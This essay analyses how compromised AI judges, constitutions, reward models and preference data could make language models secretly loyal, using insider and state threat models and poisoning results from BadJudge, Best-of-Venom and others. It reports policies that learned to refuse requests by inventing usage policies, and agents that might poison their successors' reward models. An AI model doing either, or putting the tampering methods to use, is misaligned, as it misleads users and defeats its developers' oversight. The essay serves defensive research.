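# Compromised AI Feedback as a Route to Secretly Loyal Language Models

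## What is a secretly loyal model, and where does AI feedback enter training?

A secretly loyal language model is one that someone has deliberately trained to advance the interests of a particular person, company, state or group, called its principal, without the knowledge of the people who run, audit and use it. For example, a purchasing tool might bias its advice towards one bidder, or a coding assistant might leave a vulnerability that a foreign intelligence service knows how to exploit.

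Developers build language models in two broad stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text, which produces a model that continues documents. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which such a model, asked to complete a sentence about the American president in 2006, names George W. Bush and then continues with gambling legislation and calendar trivia. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Much of it consists of having the model generate answers, grading them, and adjusting the weights to make the better ones more likely.

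Those grades once came mostly from people. Today another model supplies many of them, and training signals from that source are called AI feedback. The model being trained, which customers will later use, is the policy. The model that scores or compares its answers is the judge. The judge bases its verdicts on a constitution, a set of written principles; the word also covers behaviour specifications and grading rubrics. Training this way gives one scoring model and a few pages of text a good deal of influence over the policy. Could someone who controlled either of them make a production model secretly loyal?

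### Loyalty, disclosure and breadth

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The summary in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. The stricter definition is better for discussing what an attacker could do.

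Kwon and colleagues classify such loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. At the narrow end, the attacker fixes one trigger in advance, and at the broad end, the model checks every context for a chance to help the principal. Action breadth ranges from a single act the attacker specified in advance to whatever the model chooses at the time.

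Suppose a hospital group buys an assistant that reads bids and recommends suppliers, and someone at the developer has secretly trained it to favour one supplier, a hypothetical firm called Tessaly. In the narrowest version, the assistant moves Tessaly to the top of the list when a specific phrase appears in the tender, and otherwise behaves normally. In the broadest, it looks for ways to help Tessaly in every conversation. It may dwell on a rival's late deliveries, propose a contract requirement that only Tessaly meets, or recommend the rival when Tessaly's bid is so weak that favouring it would look strange.

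The LessWrong essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* describes secret loyalties as most dangerous when they are broad on either dimension. Its example of a narrow loyalty is a model that behaves normally on 99% of queries but nudges conversations about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions towards Pyongyang's framing. This loyalty is only relatively narrow, because it activates on a family of topics and the model has to work out the wording of each nudge itself.

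For loyalties with a definite activation condition there is a definition that one can measure. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), whose experiments installed loyalties in Qwen models by fine-tuning them directly, treats the loyalty as a shift in probabilities. Write $F_A$ for the event that an output favours principal $A$, and $c$ for the activation condition. Then, in symbols,

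$$P_{\text{loyal}}(F_A \mid c) > P_{\text{base}}(F_A \mid c), \qquad P_{\text{loyal}}(F_A \mid \text{not } c) \approx P_{\text{base}}(F_A \mid \text{not } c),$$

where "base" means the same model before anyone tampered with it. The gap in the first expression is the strength of the loyalty. Selectivity is how well the second one holds, and also how reliably the favour stays away from other people and firms. The paper further requires that someone install the shift before deployment, that the model not reveal it, and that it do harm once active.

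The assistant in the Tessaly case would not be secretly loyal if the developer's product page had announced that it gives preference to Tessaly, a commercial partner, even if its recommendations were word for word the same. The hospital could then discount the advice or buy something else. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties like this one, but they call for technical defences against secret loyalties because these are designed to escape all three.

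A model could also come to overrate Tessaly by accident, because its training text happened to be full of the firm's well-written brochures. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, also on LessWrong, separates the origin of a hidden motivation (inserted by an attacker or emerging from training) from its content (a loyalty or something else). Its author expects most cases to pair insertion with loyalty, or accident with some stranger goal such as a drive for self-preservation. An accidental bias towards Tessaly fits neither pairing, and the same may be true of Grok 4's habit of looking up Elon Musk's views before answering. The hospital overpays whether the bias was inserted or accidental, but the difference matters a lot to an investigator, because with an accident nobody studied the audit beforehand and there is nobody to deter.

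A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a specific trigger switches on, whomever that behaviour serves. If a set phrase in the tender made the assistant crash, the assistant would have a backdoor but no loyalty. If the phrase made it rank Tessaly first, it would have both. The version that weighs each tender on its facts has a loyalty but no fixed trigger for a defender to find.

Loyalties also differ in kind. The essay on schemer motivations lists promoting the principal's interests, obeying the principal more readily than anyone else, and showing the principal too much regard, by flattering them or trusting their word too much. These require very different amounts of learning. An assistant that overrates Tessaly needs only one skewed estimate, while an assistant that promotes Tessaly's interests has to work out what those interests are in situations that nobody trained it on. A scoring model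 could most obviously pass on the skewed estimate.

### One prompt, eight answers

A program can often check the policy's answers in mathematics and code, but it can't check a supplier recommendation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that training on such questions still relies mainly on feedback from humans or models. Their experiment, which they ran at Meta, is fairly representative of a current pipeline.

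Suppose one of the training prompts had asked which of three bidders should supply a hospital's infusion pumps. The policy, which is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of the runs, writes eight answers, with some randomness so that they differ. The judge reads the prompt with each answer and grades the answer from 0 to 9, under rules that stress precise instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. Liu and colleagues get a finer signal by averaging over all the possible grades, weighting each grade $x$ by the probability $p(x)$ that the judge gives it: $s = \sum_x x\,p(x)$. An answer on the border between 6 and 7 might score 6.4.

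The next step turns scores into pushes on the weights. The algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, and it compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group (eight), $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores. The advantage $\hat{A}_{i,t}$ is the direction and size of the push on token $t$ of answer $i$. The right-hand side does not depend on $t$, so every token of an answer gets the same push, whether or not it affected the grade.

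The update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule keeps each step small by removing the incentive to move a token's probability far from its previous value. The process then repeats with the next batch of prompts. Liu and colleagues had about 117,000 prompts and trained for up to 1,200 steps.

Suppose the judge grades the eight pump answers 6, 6, 5, 7, 6, 5, 7, 6. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the sevens get an advantage of +1.41, the fives −1.41 and the sixes 0. Now suppose the judge has a one-point preference for Tessaly, and only the first two answers recommend it. Their grades rise to 7, which moves the mean to 6.25 and the standard deviation to 0.83. Both answers now get an advantage of +0.90, the same as the two that scored 7 without the preference. The two remaining sixes drop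 from 0 to −0.30, although their text has not changed.

Dividing by the standard deviation also means that, if all eight answers would otherwise tie and one gets a bonus, the size of the bonus doesn't matter. That answer's advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, about 2.65, whether the bonus is a full point or a tenth of one. Real scores vary, and on any single prompt the variation can hide a small bonus. Over many thousands of prompts, the variation tends to average out, while the effect of a consistent bonus remains.

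### The objective

Behind these steps stands a quantity that training of this kind tries, ideally, to make as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The policy has weights $\theta$ and gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Prompts come from the prompt set $\mathcal{D}$, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and $r(x,y)$ is the score. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the policy before reinforcement learning began. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge.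 The formula is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty. GRPO replaces the raw score with the standardised advantage, so it only approximately optimises this formula.

For $\beta$ above zero one can solve for the best policy exactly:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

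where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a judge adds a bonus $b$ to every answer that favours Tessaly. At this optimum the odds of such an answer, against one of equal merit, grow by a factor of $e^{b/\beta}$. That is about 2.7 when the bonus equals $\beta$ and about 20 when it is three times as large. Actual runs stop well short of the optimum, so these are upper ends. The formula also contains a limit on the attacker. The starting model's probability multiplies everything, so an answer that it would never write stays unwritten, however highly the judge would have scored it.

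Developers choose the penalty's weight, $\beta$. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04. Liu and colleagues set it to zero because the penalty did not improve their results, so nothing in their objective keeps the policy close to its starting point.

The policies trained under reasoning judges, which write out their thinking before grading, learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and append an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. Judges gave these responses high scores. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, the small Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash around 90% of the time. Nobody had written such a preference into the instructions, and the scoring prompt even included a rule against answers that try to win high scores. Several judges happened to share this weakness, and the policy found it by trial and error. A planted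 preference for one firm is a different thing to learn, but the policy would also pick it up through the judge's scores.

### From Constitutional AI to reasoning judges

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, brought written principles into this kind of training on a large scale. The method had two phases.

The first was critique and rewriting. Bai and colleagues took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, roughly three quarters of them machine-written. The model answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time under a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen. A model that criticises, rewrites or ranks answers under such principles is called a constitution model. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the rewritten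 answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

In the second phase, the fine-tuned model generated two answers to each prompt. The researchers gave another model the conversation, one randomly drawn principle and the two answers, marked A and B, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "A" and "B" as a preference label. They combined 182,831 of these harmlessness labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and used them to train a reward model, which assigns each answer a single number. They then trained the policy to raise that number.

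Bai and colleagues used no human labels for harmfulness, relying on a short list of instructions instead of the tens of thousands of human labels that the usual method needed. They admit that they chose the instructions in a fairly ad hoc way, and say the instructions are worth studying carefully because they contain so few bits of information.

Training pipelines from 2025 and 2026 still use AI feedback, but most of their components have changed. Lambert describes how judges that explain their reasoning before choosing have largely replaced comparing the probabilities of two letters. Liu and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the grades that a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to answers in about 164,000 training examples. These smaller models then served as judges, grading the policy's answers during its training. The reasoning judges also learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's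 written reasoning, and Liu and colleagues found that step essential.

Rubrics are the other large change. Lambert reports that since late 2024, developers have increasingly given each training prompt its own checklist, usually written by a model. One of his examples, for a request about a museum exhibition, has ten criteria, some of them hard rules and some looser principles. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the judge a high-quality reference answer, which substantially improves the accuracy of weaker judges. Developers still use general documents too. Anthropic trains on an updated constitution, and OpenAI has trained reasoning models to refer to its written behaviour policies.

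### Where someone could intervene

An attacker outside the training process has to interfere with it at some point. The essay on schemer motivations lists tampering with data, poisoning a human feedback signal and editing weights among the ways to do this, and notes that defenders control the places where such interference happens. When the feedback comes from a model, there are six such places.

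| Point | What sits there | How far a change reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The principles, specification or rubrics behind the verdicts | Every verdict that draws on the altered passage, and every later model that trains on the same text |
| Judge prompt | The template that gives the judge its instructions, worked examples and scoring format | Every score under that template, while the constitution itself stays as it was |
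| Judge weights | The parameters of the judge or reward model | Every score in every run that uses this copy |
| Judge training data | The graded answers, comparisons or written reasoning from which the judge learned | Every judge that learns from them, and through it every policy |
| Stored labels | Verdicts on file between judging and training | The altered verdicts, plus whatever a model generalises from them |
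| Prompt set | The questions on which the policy practises | Which subjects come up for scoring at all |

Not every pipeline has all six in the same form. Bai and colleagues stored the judge's preference labels in a file and trained the reward model on them. Liu and colleagues had no such file between the judge and the policy, but one step earlier they used grades from gpt-oss-120b as labels to train the judge. Where every prompt has its own rubric, the constitution is a very large set of rubrics that probably no one reads in full, and the template a model uses to write them matters more than any single rubric.

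The prompt set determines whether a judge's preference can affect training, but changing it, unlike changing the other parts, doesn't alter any verdict. In the simple case, a judge that favours Tessaly can show that preference only on questions where Tessaly could come up, and a run about poetry and birthday speeches has few of those. Bai and colleagues added more than 965,000 machine-written prompts for the reinforcement-learning phase alone, so whoever steers a generator of that kind can influence which subjects the prompts cover.

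The six points also differ in how much influence they give an attacker. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes all the answers itself and receives only one number for each, so an attacker who controls only the scores can pick among the answers but cannot add text. Critique and rewriting gives an attacker more influence because the constitution model writes text that the policy trains on word for word. A changed principle can therefore put sentences into the training data that the policy would not have produced unprompted.

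## Who could take control of the judge or the constitution, and why?

Nearly all the intervention points lie inside the developer. Anyone can plant text on a public website and hope it ends up in a pretraining dataset, but most post-training data comes from private sources. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) conclude in *AI Integrity* that tampering with post-training data usually takes inside access. That rules out many potential attackers, including most terrorist groups, which they expect could do little more than crudely poison public datasets. It leaves the developer's own staff, states that can recruit or hack them, suppliers whose models or data the developer imports, and AI systems that already do some of the developer's work.

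### Who can reach what

Suppose a developer divides the work in a conventional way. One team maintains the judge, another writes the constitution, a third assembles the prompts, and someone senior approves releases. Companies publish little about their actual arrangements, but under this one each attacker's reach would look roughly like this:

| Attacker | Within reach | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
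| Researcher who maintains the judge | Judge prompt, judge weights, judge training data, usually the stored labels | The constitution, the prompt set and the decision to release |
| Senior executive | The constitution, by ordering a revision; the other five points through subordinates | Technical changes, without an engineer or an AI agent to make them |
| State with an agent inside | Whatever the agent's job covers, plus whatever the state's hackers can add | Official backing when a colleague questions a change |
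| Supplier of an open-weight judge or a preference dataset | Judge weights or judge training data, before the developer downloads them | The constitution, the judge prompt, the prompt set and any labels the developer makes itself |
| AI system working in the pipeline | Whatever its permissions cover, which may include rubrics, prompts, labels and the judge's code | Release decisions, which people still make |

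The researcher could hide tampering most easily, since changing the judge is the researcher's job. Judges develop flaws that need regular correction. Meta's, for example, gave high scores to refusals based on invented policies. A correction that also gave Tessaly a fraction of a point would be one of many. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior staff have hands-on access to training and that their actions are less visible than an executive's. They also think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than pretraining data.

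The legal threat to such a person is unclear unless a foreign government is involved, in which case American espionage law clearly applies. Otherwise, prosecutors would probably use computer-fraud law, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether that law covers an employee who subverts a model through access the company granted. The researcher also faces a practical difficulty, because other teams decide what the judge scores, and one of them might drop procurement questions altogether.

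An executive has authority over all six points. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. They cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents for what unaccountable leaders do. But an executive who uses this authority creates witnesses, because other employees can read a revised constitution and the judge team will remember who gave them an odd instruction.

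Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. States have money, knowledge of undisclosed software vulnerabilities and a record of attacking industrial control systems, though discovery would harm them diplomatically and perhaps bring retaliation. For this route, a state's money doesn't help much if its agent works on the wrong team. Someone recruited from the team that builds the company's billing software, for example, would need stolen credentials to access a judge.

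The supplier is an exception because it doesn't need inside access. The judges in the Meta experiment learned from grades produced by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. A bias in that model's grading, planted or accidental, could have passed into the judges without anyone entering Meta's systems. A supplier can reach many developers this way, but it can't choose the policy, write the judge prompt or prevent a developer from training the judge further. Banerjee and Aarne also mention that where a company trains on users' thumbs-up ratings, a coordinated group of users could try to reward the answers it wants.

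AI systems have quickly moved into this work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, published by the safety organisation Apollo Research, that developers have almost entirely handed the job of supplying the reward signal in post-training to AI agents. They add that a misaligned agent could corrupt its successor, for example by poisoning reward models or preference datasets. People see very little of what these agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that those 50 are at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Senior staff still make consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model.

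An AI agent that tampers with a judge creates a secret loyalty if somebody told it to do so or if it was already loyal to somebody. If it is passing on goals of its own, there is no principal and so no secret loyalty. For this route, then, the agent matters mostly as an accomplice, since an executive who can give it the job depends on fewer engineers keeping quiet.

### How little it takes to corrupt a judge

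In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much control an attacker needs over a judge's training data. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, to grade answers from 1 to 5, and poisoned part of its training data so that the judge would link a trigger with the top grade. They also trained a second model to put the trigger into every answer. The judge then graded the second model's answers to 80 questions from MT-Bench, a standard set of open-ended prompts.

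They compared three levels of access. With 10% of the data poisoned and a rare word as the trigger, the results were:

| Access | What the attacker controls | Mean grade, clean judge | Mean grade, poisoned judge | Share of top grades, poisoned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (text planted on the web) | The text of some examples | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Partial (a malicious annotator) | The text and its grades | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25% |
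| Full (poisoned weights, or sabotage from inside) | The text, the grades and the choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

The full-access attack still worked when Tong and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the data (about 1,000 of 100,000 examples). The mean grade rose from 1.4 to 4.6. The judge gave the top grade 81.2% of the time according to the paper's results section, or 76.4% according to its introduction. On ordinary answers, the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini fell by around five percentage points. The clean judge had agreed with it only 42.5% of the time, so a developer could easily mistake such a drop for noise.

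The weakest level of access looks much less dangerous. When the trigger was a writing style or a sentence structure instead of a rare word, it gained the attacker nothing, and the mean grade fell slightly. The greater concern is therefore people who can set the grades or hand over finished weights, in practice the judge's maintainer and its supplier. Averaging the weights of two judges built from the same base model is a simple defense against the supplier. Even when both judges were poisoned, it cut the share of top grades from 93.8% to zero. Some developers already merge judges this way to combine their skills, and they could remove a backdoor without knowing it was there.

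In a related result, Bowers and colleagues (Anthropic, 2026) report that a small, constant number of poisoned examples installed a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens text for harmful content, whatever the size of the training set. They also report that an insider could probably do this without the company's testers noticing.

*BadJudge* shows that a judge can be corrupted, but it doesn't show that this corrupts a policy trained on the judge's grades, because Tong and colleagues trained no model on them. The model that benefited had already learned to write the trigger from data the experimenters controlled. In a reinforcement-learning run, the policy would have to produce the rare word by chance before the judge could reward it, and it might never do so. If the trigger were a supplier's name, such as Tessaly, a policy that answers questions about infusion pumps would mention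 it anyway. But these experiments didn't measure whether the policy would come to favour Tessaly, or how strongly.

### Power, and the case for waiting

The most ambitious motive is political power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to produce, which naturally distributes power. Advanced AI could remove this dependence. The report focuses on systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Leaders could use such systems as a workforce loyal only to them, someone could give the systems loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves.

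Corrupting the judge is one conceivable way to give a model hidden loyalties. Executives and states are the obvious candidates, since they already run organisations that could use a workforce of secretly loyal models. Kwon and colleagues give a hostile state and an AI company executive as examples of principals.

Davidson later argued in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note, that these attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research and development, because a loyal model could then tamper with the training of its successors. He wants work on defences to start now because techniques take time to improve and a company may need years of notice to build something like a complete record of its training data.

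Banerjee, writing separately, concludes that a rational attacker will wait for capability thresholds of this kind. A loyal model that can't do much for its principal is worth little. The next release soon replaces it, and planting the loyalty again means risking discovery again. The premise behind this argument, that the payoff from controlling AI systems grows with their capability and autonomy, appears in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, by Joe Kwon. Banerjee worries most about company leaders and states, and leaders in particular are likely to keep their access long after AI has taken over most research jobs.

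This seems basically right for someone who wants to seize power, but they may not have to wait long. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that the model did most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised. Frontier companies expect AI agents to run the whole process without people between 2027 and 2028. Those forecasts may well be too optimistic, but placing a human agent in the right team could take that long, so a patient state would have reason to start recruiting already.

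An attacker who waits may also face better security. Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have tamper-proof records of all their training data by the time such attacks could be catastrophic. In his note for Forethought, he also suspects that today's companies can't even reliably stop someone from swapping a widely deployed model for another. If he is right on both counts, the potential gains from an attack and the defenses against it will both grow, and it isn't clear which will grow faster.

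The waiting argument also assumes that every new model needs a new attack. That is plausible if the developer replaces the judge with each generation. But a constitution can stay in use much longer, so someone might alter it early in the hope that a more capable model will later train on the same passage.

An attempt to make AI systems loyal could also fail. The essay on schemer motivations describes an attacker who hands power to apparently loyal systems and then discovers that they have some other goal. Its author doubts that this risk would put people off, and thinks many attackers would accept a 90% risk of an AI takeover for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

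### Bias that pays today

None of this gives a firm that only wants to sell more infusion pumps a reason to wait. Tessaly would profit from the first tender it won. The assistant would only need to rate one supplier slightly too highly, which current models can do, and would not need to be good at AI research or plan for its successors.

The attacker could also plausibly claim that the loyalty was an accident. After people discovered that Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's views, its developer xAI acknowledged that this was unintended and, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, attributed it to the model's knowledge of who made it. An investigator who found a bias towards Tessaly would probably also suspect an accident first. The essay on schemer motivations argues more generally that if accidental loyalties are common, they provide cover for deliberate ones, and that a quirk that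 looks ordinary might prompt a closer look at the model without making anyone suspect an employee.

Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated groups off their list of main attackers because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. Their example is a criminal who buys certain shares and then makes language models overly optimistic about them. This person can't predict how far the models will influence actual trades, has to coordinate the timing, and trades in a market where regulators look for unusual activity. These are good objections to a trading scheme, but they apply less well to a pump manufacturer, which doesn't need to time anything and would gain if models favored its pumps even modestly across enough tenders.

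A better objection is that Tessaly has nobody inside an AI developer. It would have to bribe an employee, who would be risking a well-paid career, or get a developer to adopt a biased judge or dataset and hope it worked. That makes an outside firm an unlikely attacker for now. An insider with a stake in Tessaly is more plausible, since they wouldn't have to negotiate a bribe or trust an accomplice. The essay on schemer motivations estimates that most employees of an AI lab are, by default, both self-interested and able to subvert the pipeline, and that far fewer people combine such access with a deeply unpopular ideology.

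It is easier to see why someone would want political bias, but Banerjee and Aarne also consider it easier to catch. They rank systematic ideological bias as the least concerning form of subversion because it shows up consistently. Evaluators can ask a model about sensitive subjects repeatedly, and OpenAI and Anthropic have built tests for this. Even then, people disagree about what a neutral answer would be, and Banerjee and Aarne concede that removing a bias is harder than finding it. Evaluators must also think to test the right subject. A test about political parties might miss a government's attempt to get gentler treatment of a single border dispute, and no standard political test covers favoritism toward one maker of infusion pumps.

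Kwon and colleagues call secret loyalties a neglected but tractable threat. The threat is tractable in large part because a loyalty has a specific principal, so auditors can check the plausible names one by one. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior officials and AI company leaders, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 when every insider with access to training is included. The list for a commercial bias would be much longer, because it would include every company with something to sell.

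## What does a model learn when its judge favours a person or group?

A judge can most easily pass on a preference when the policy's answers differ openly in how they treat the principal. Suppose one answer recommends pumps from Tessaly, the principal, and another recommends a rival's. If the judge scores the first a little higher than its quality deserves, the policy tends to learn the preference. How strongly the policy learns it depends a lot on how often it favoured Tessaly before training. A later section covers whether a preference can also pass through scores on unrelated text.

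### A bonus that only settles near-ties

Suppose the judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers about infusion pumps, each with one answer favouring Tessaly and one favouring a rival. In 900 pairs one answer is clearly better, and the judge picks it. Tessaly wins 450 of these. The other 100 pairs are near-ties, which an unbiased judge would split about evenly. This judge's bonus is just big enough to give Tessaly all of them, so Tessaly wins 550 of the 1,000 comparisons. The judge has never preferred a clearly worse answer, and it agrees with an unbiased judge on about 95% of the pairs.

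The policy still drifts towards Tessaly, because the near-ties all push it that way. The 900 clear verdicts push it towards Tessaly as often as away, so they cancel out on the choice of supplier.

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. If training could see nothing about an answer except which firm it recommends, recommending Tessaly would earn an extra $\ln(550/450)$, or about 0.20. At the optimum described earlier, the odds of a Tessaly recommendation then grow by a factor of

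$$e^{0.20/\beta} \approx (550/450)^{1/\beta}.$$

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses $\beta = 0.1$, which makes the factor about 7.4. A policy that initially recommended Tessaly 10% of the time would then do so 45% of the time. One that started at 50% would reach 88%, and one that started at 1% would reach 7%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study models that agree with users' false beliefs, but their theorem covers any behaviour. Let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's answers that show the behaviour, and let $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ be the average rewards of answers with and without it. When optimisation is weak, the share changes by roughly

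$$\Delta p \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0).$$

The direction of the drift depends only on the average reward gap, so the bonus can set it without deciding many comparisons. The size of the drift also depends on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that favour Tessaly. This factor is 0.25 when half the answers do and below 0.01 when 1% do. Under strong optimisation, the average gap no longer reliably predicts the drift, because a few answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh it and even reverse the direction.

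A real reward model sees the whole answer. If it measured quality perfectly, it would learn the judge's actual rule, and a policy trained on it would still recommend the rival whenever the rival was clearly better. This loyalty would be mild, because the hospital would lose little on any one close tender, but Tessaly would win nearly all of them. Whether the loyalty stays that mild depends on how far the reward model extends the preference beyond the cases it was learned from.

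### Promoting a name with corrupted preferences

The older experiments on this question corrupt only part of the preference dataset that a pipeline learns from. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tried to make a policy mention one of six names, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and Planned Parenthood, either positively or negatively. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) inserted mentions of Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, but tied them to a trigger. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) also used a trigger, but to elicit harmful answers instead of favouritism. It is useful here because it measures the reward model and the policy separately.

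The three studies trained their policies differently. In best-of-N training, the policy generates several answers to each prompt (32 here) and trains on the one the reward model scores highest. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an earlier method related to GRPO.

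| Study | Policy and training | Share of data corrupted | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 XXL (11 billion parameters), three rounds of best-of-N | 1% or 4.6% of preference pairs, plus 5.1% or 2.3% of the fine-tuning examples | 18 of 24 attacks succeeded; in 10 of the 12 positive ones, at least 95% of test prompts drew a favourable mention |
| Fu and colleagues | 21 models of up to 14 billion parameters, DPO | 3% of preference pairs | With the trigger present, mentions rose by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model |
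| Rando and Tramèr | LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, PPO | 0.5% to 10% of preference pairs | Harmful answers on trigger appeared from about 5% |

*Best-of-Venom* also provides the best evidence that a preference spreads to new comparisons. In its reward models' training data, favourable mentions won only against answers that raters had rejected or that mentioned the name unfavourably. Baumgärtner and colleagues then tested the models on pairs that were not in training, with favourable mentions set against the answers raters had originally preferred. On one of the two datasets, a clean reward model chose the mention 22% of the time and the corrupted ones 88%. The corrupted models' accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%, so a routine accuracy test would have missed the change. A reward model that learned to favour Tessaly from near-ties could plausibly also favour it when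 the other answer is clearly better, which would make the loyalty stronger than the judge's own rule.

Praise was much easier to teach than criticism. None of the attacks with a negative message came near the 95% level, and in five cases the mentions the attacker wanted stayed at 3% or lower. This suggests that Tessaly would find it easier to get the policy to praise Tessaly's pumps than to criticise a rival's.

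The results also vary in ways nobody has fully explained. In *PoisonBench*, corrupting the same share of the data raised Llama-3-8B's mentions of Trump by 86 percentage points and its mentions of Tesla by less than 6. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. Attackers and defenders would both have trouble predicting an attack's strength without testing it on the actual policy.

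### Why a corrupted reward model may not corrupt the policy

Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model is easier to corrupt than the policy trained with it. Corrupting 0.5% of the labels cut the 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on conversations with the trigger from 73% to 42.5%, so it scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. The policy needed about ten times as much corruption before it changed. A rate of 3% was enough if PPO ran for two passes over the data instead of one, or if the attack covered a single topic.

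Two things probably account for most of the gap. A reward model trained on few corrupted labels scores harmful answers only slightly above harmless ones, and few of the reinforcement-learning prompts contained the trigger, because Rando and Tramèr reused the prompts from the labelling stage. Someone who owns the judge can fix the first problem by widening the difference in scores, but the second remains unless the prompt set contains enough questions about procurement.

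DPO seems easier to corrupt than PPO. Using a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues got comparable effects on 7-billion-parameter models by corrupting 0.5% of the labels, provided they picked the examples that would influence training most. Without a trigger, they had to corrupt far more. Corrupting a quarter of the labels, chosen the same way, had about the same effect as corrupting half at random. But they were trying to make the model generally harmful, and the remaining honest labels trained directly against that. Honest labels would counteract a preference for Tessaly less, since honest verdicts on pumps don't consistently disfavour any one supplier.

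An attacker who has only the judge faces a further obstacle, because a judge can't write training text. As well as attacking the reward model, Baumgärtner and colleagues put favourable mentions into the policy's fine-tuning text, so the policy had already begun to produce them when the reward model started picking answers. They expect that an attack on the reward model alone would probably work only for names that the clean policy already mentions, in the wanted tone, in more than 5.3% of its answers. All of their combined attacks succeeded above that level, but they didn't test an attack on the reward model alone.

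Their suggested defence is therefore to take the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the policy's fine-tuning data. Their evidence comes from simulating the reverse case, in which a clean reward model re-ranked answers from a policy that had already gone through the corrupted training. They did not train the policy further on the reward model's choices. The clean model mostly chose answers without the favourable mentions until a majority of the answers contained them.

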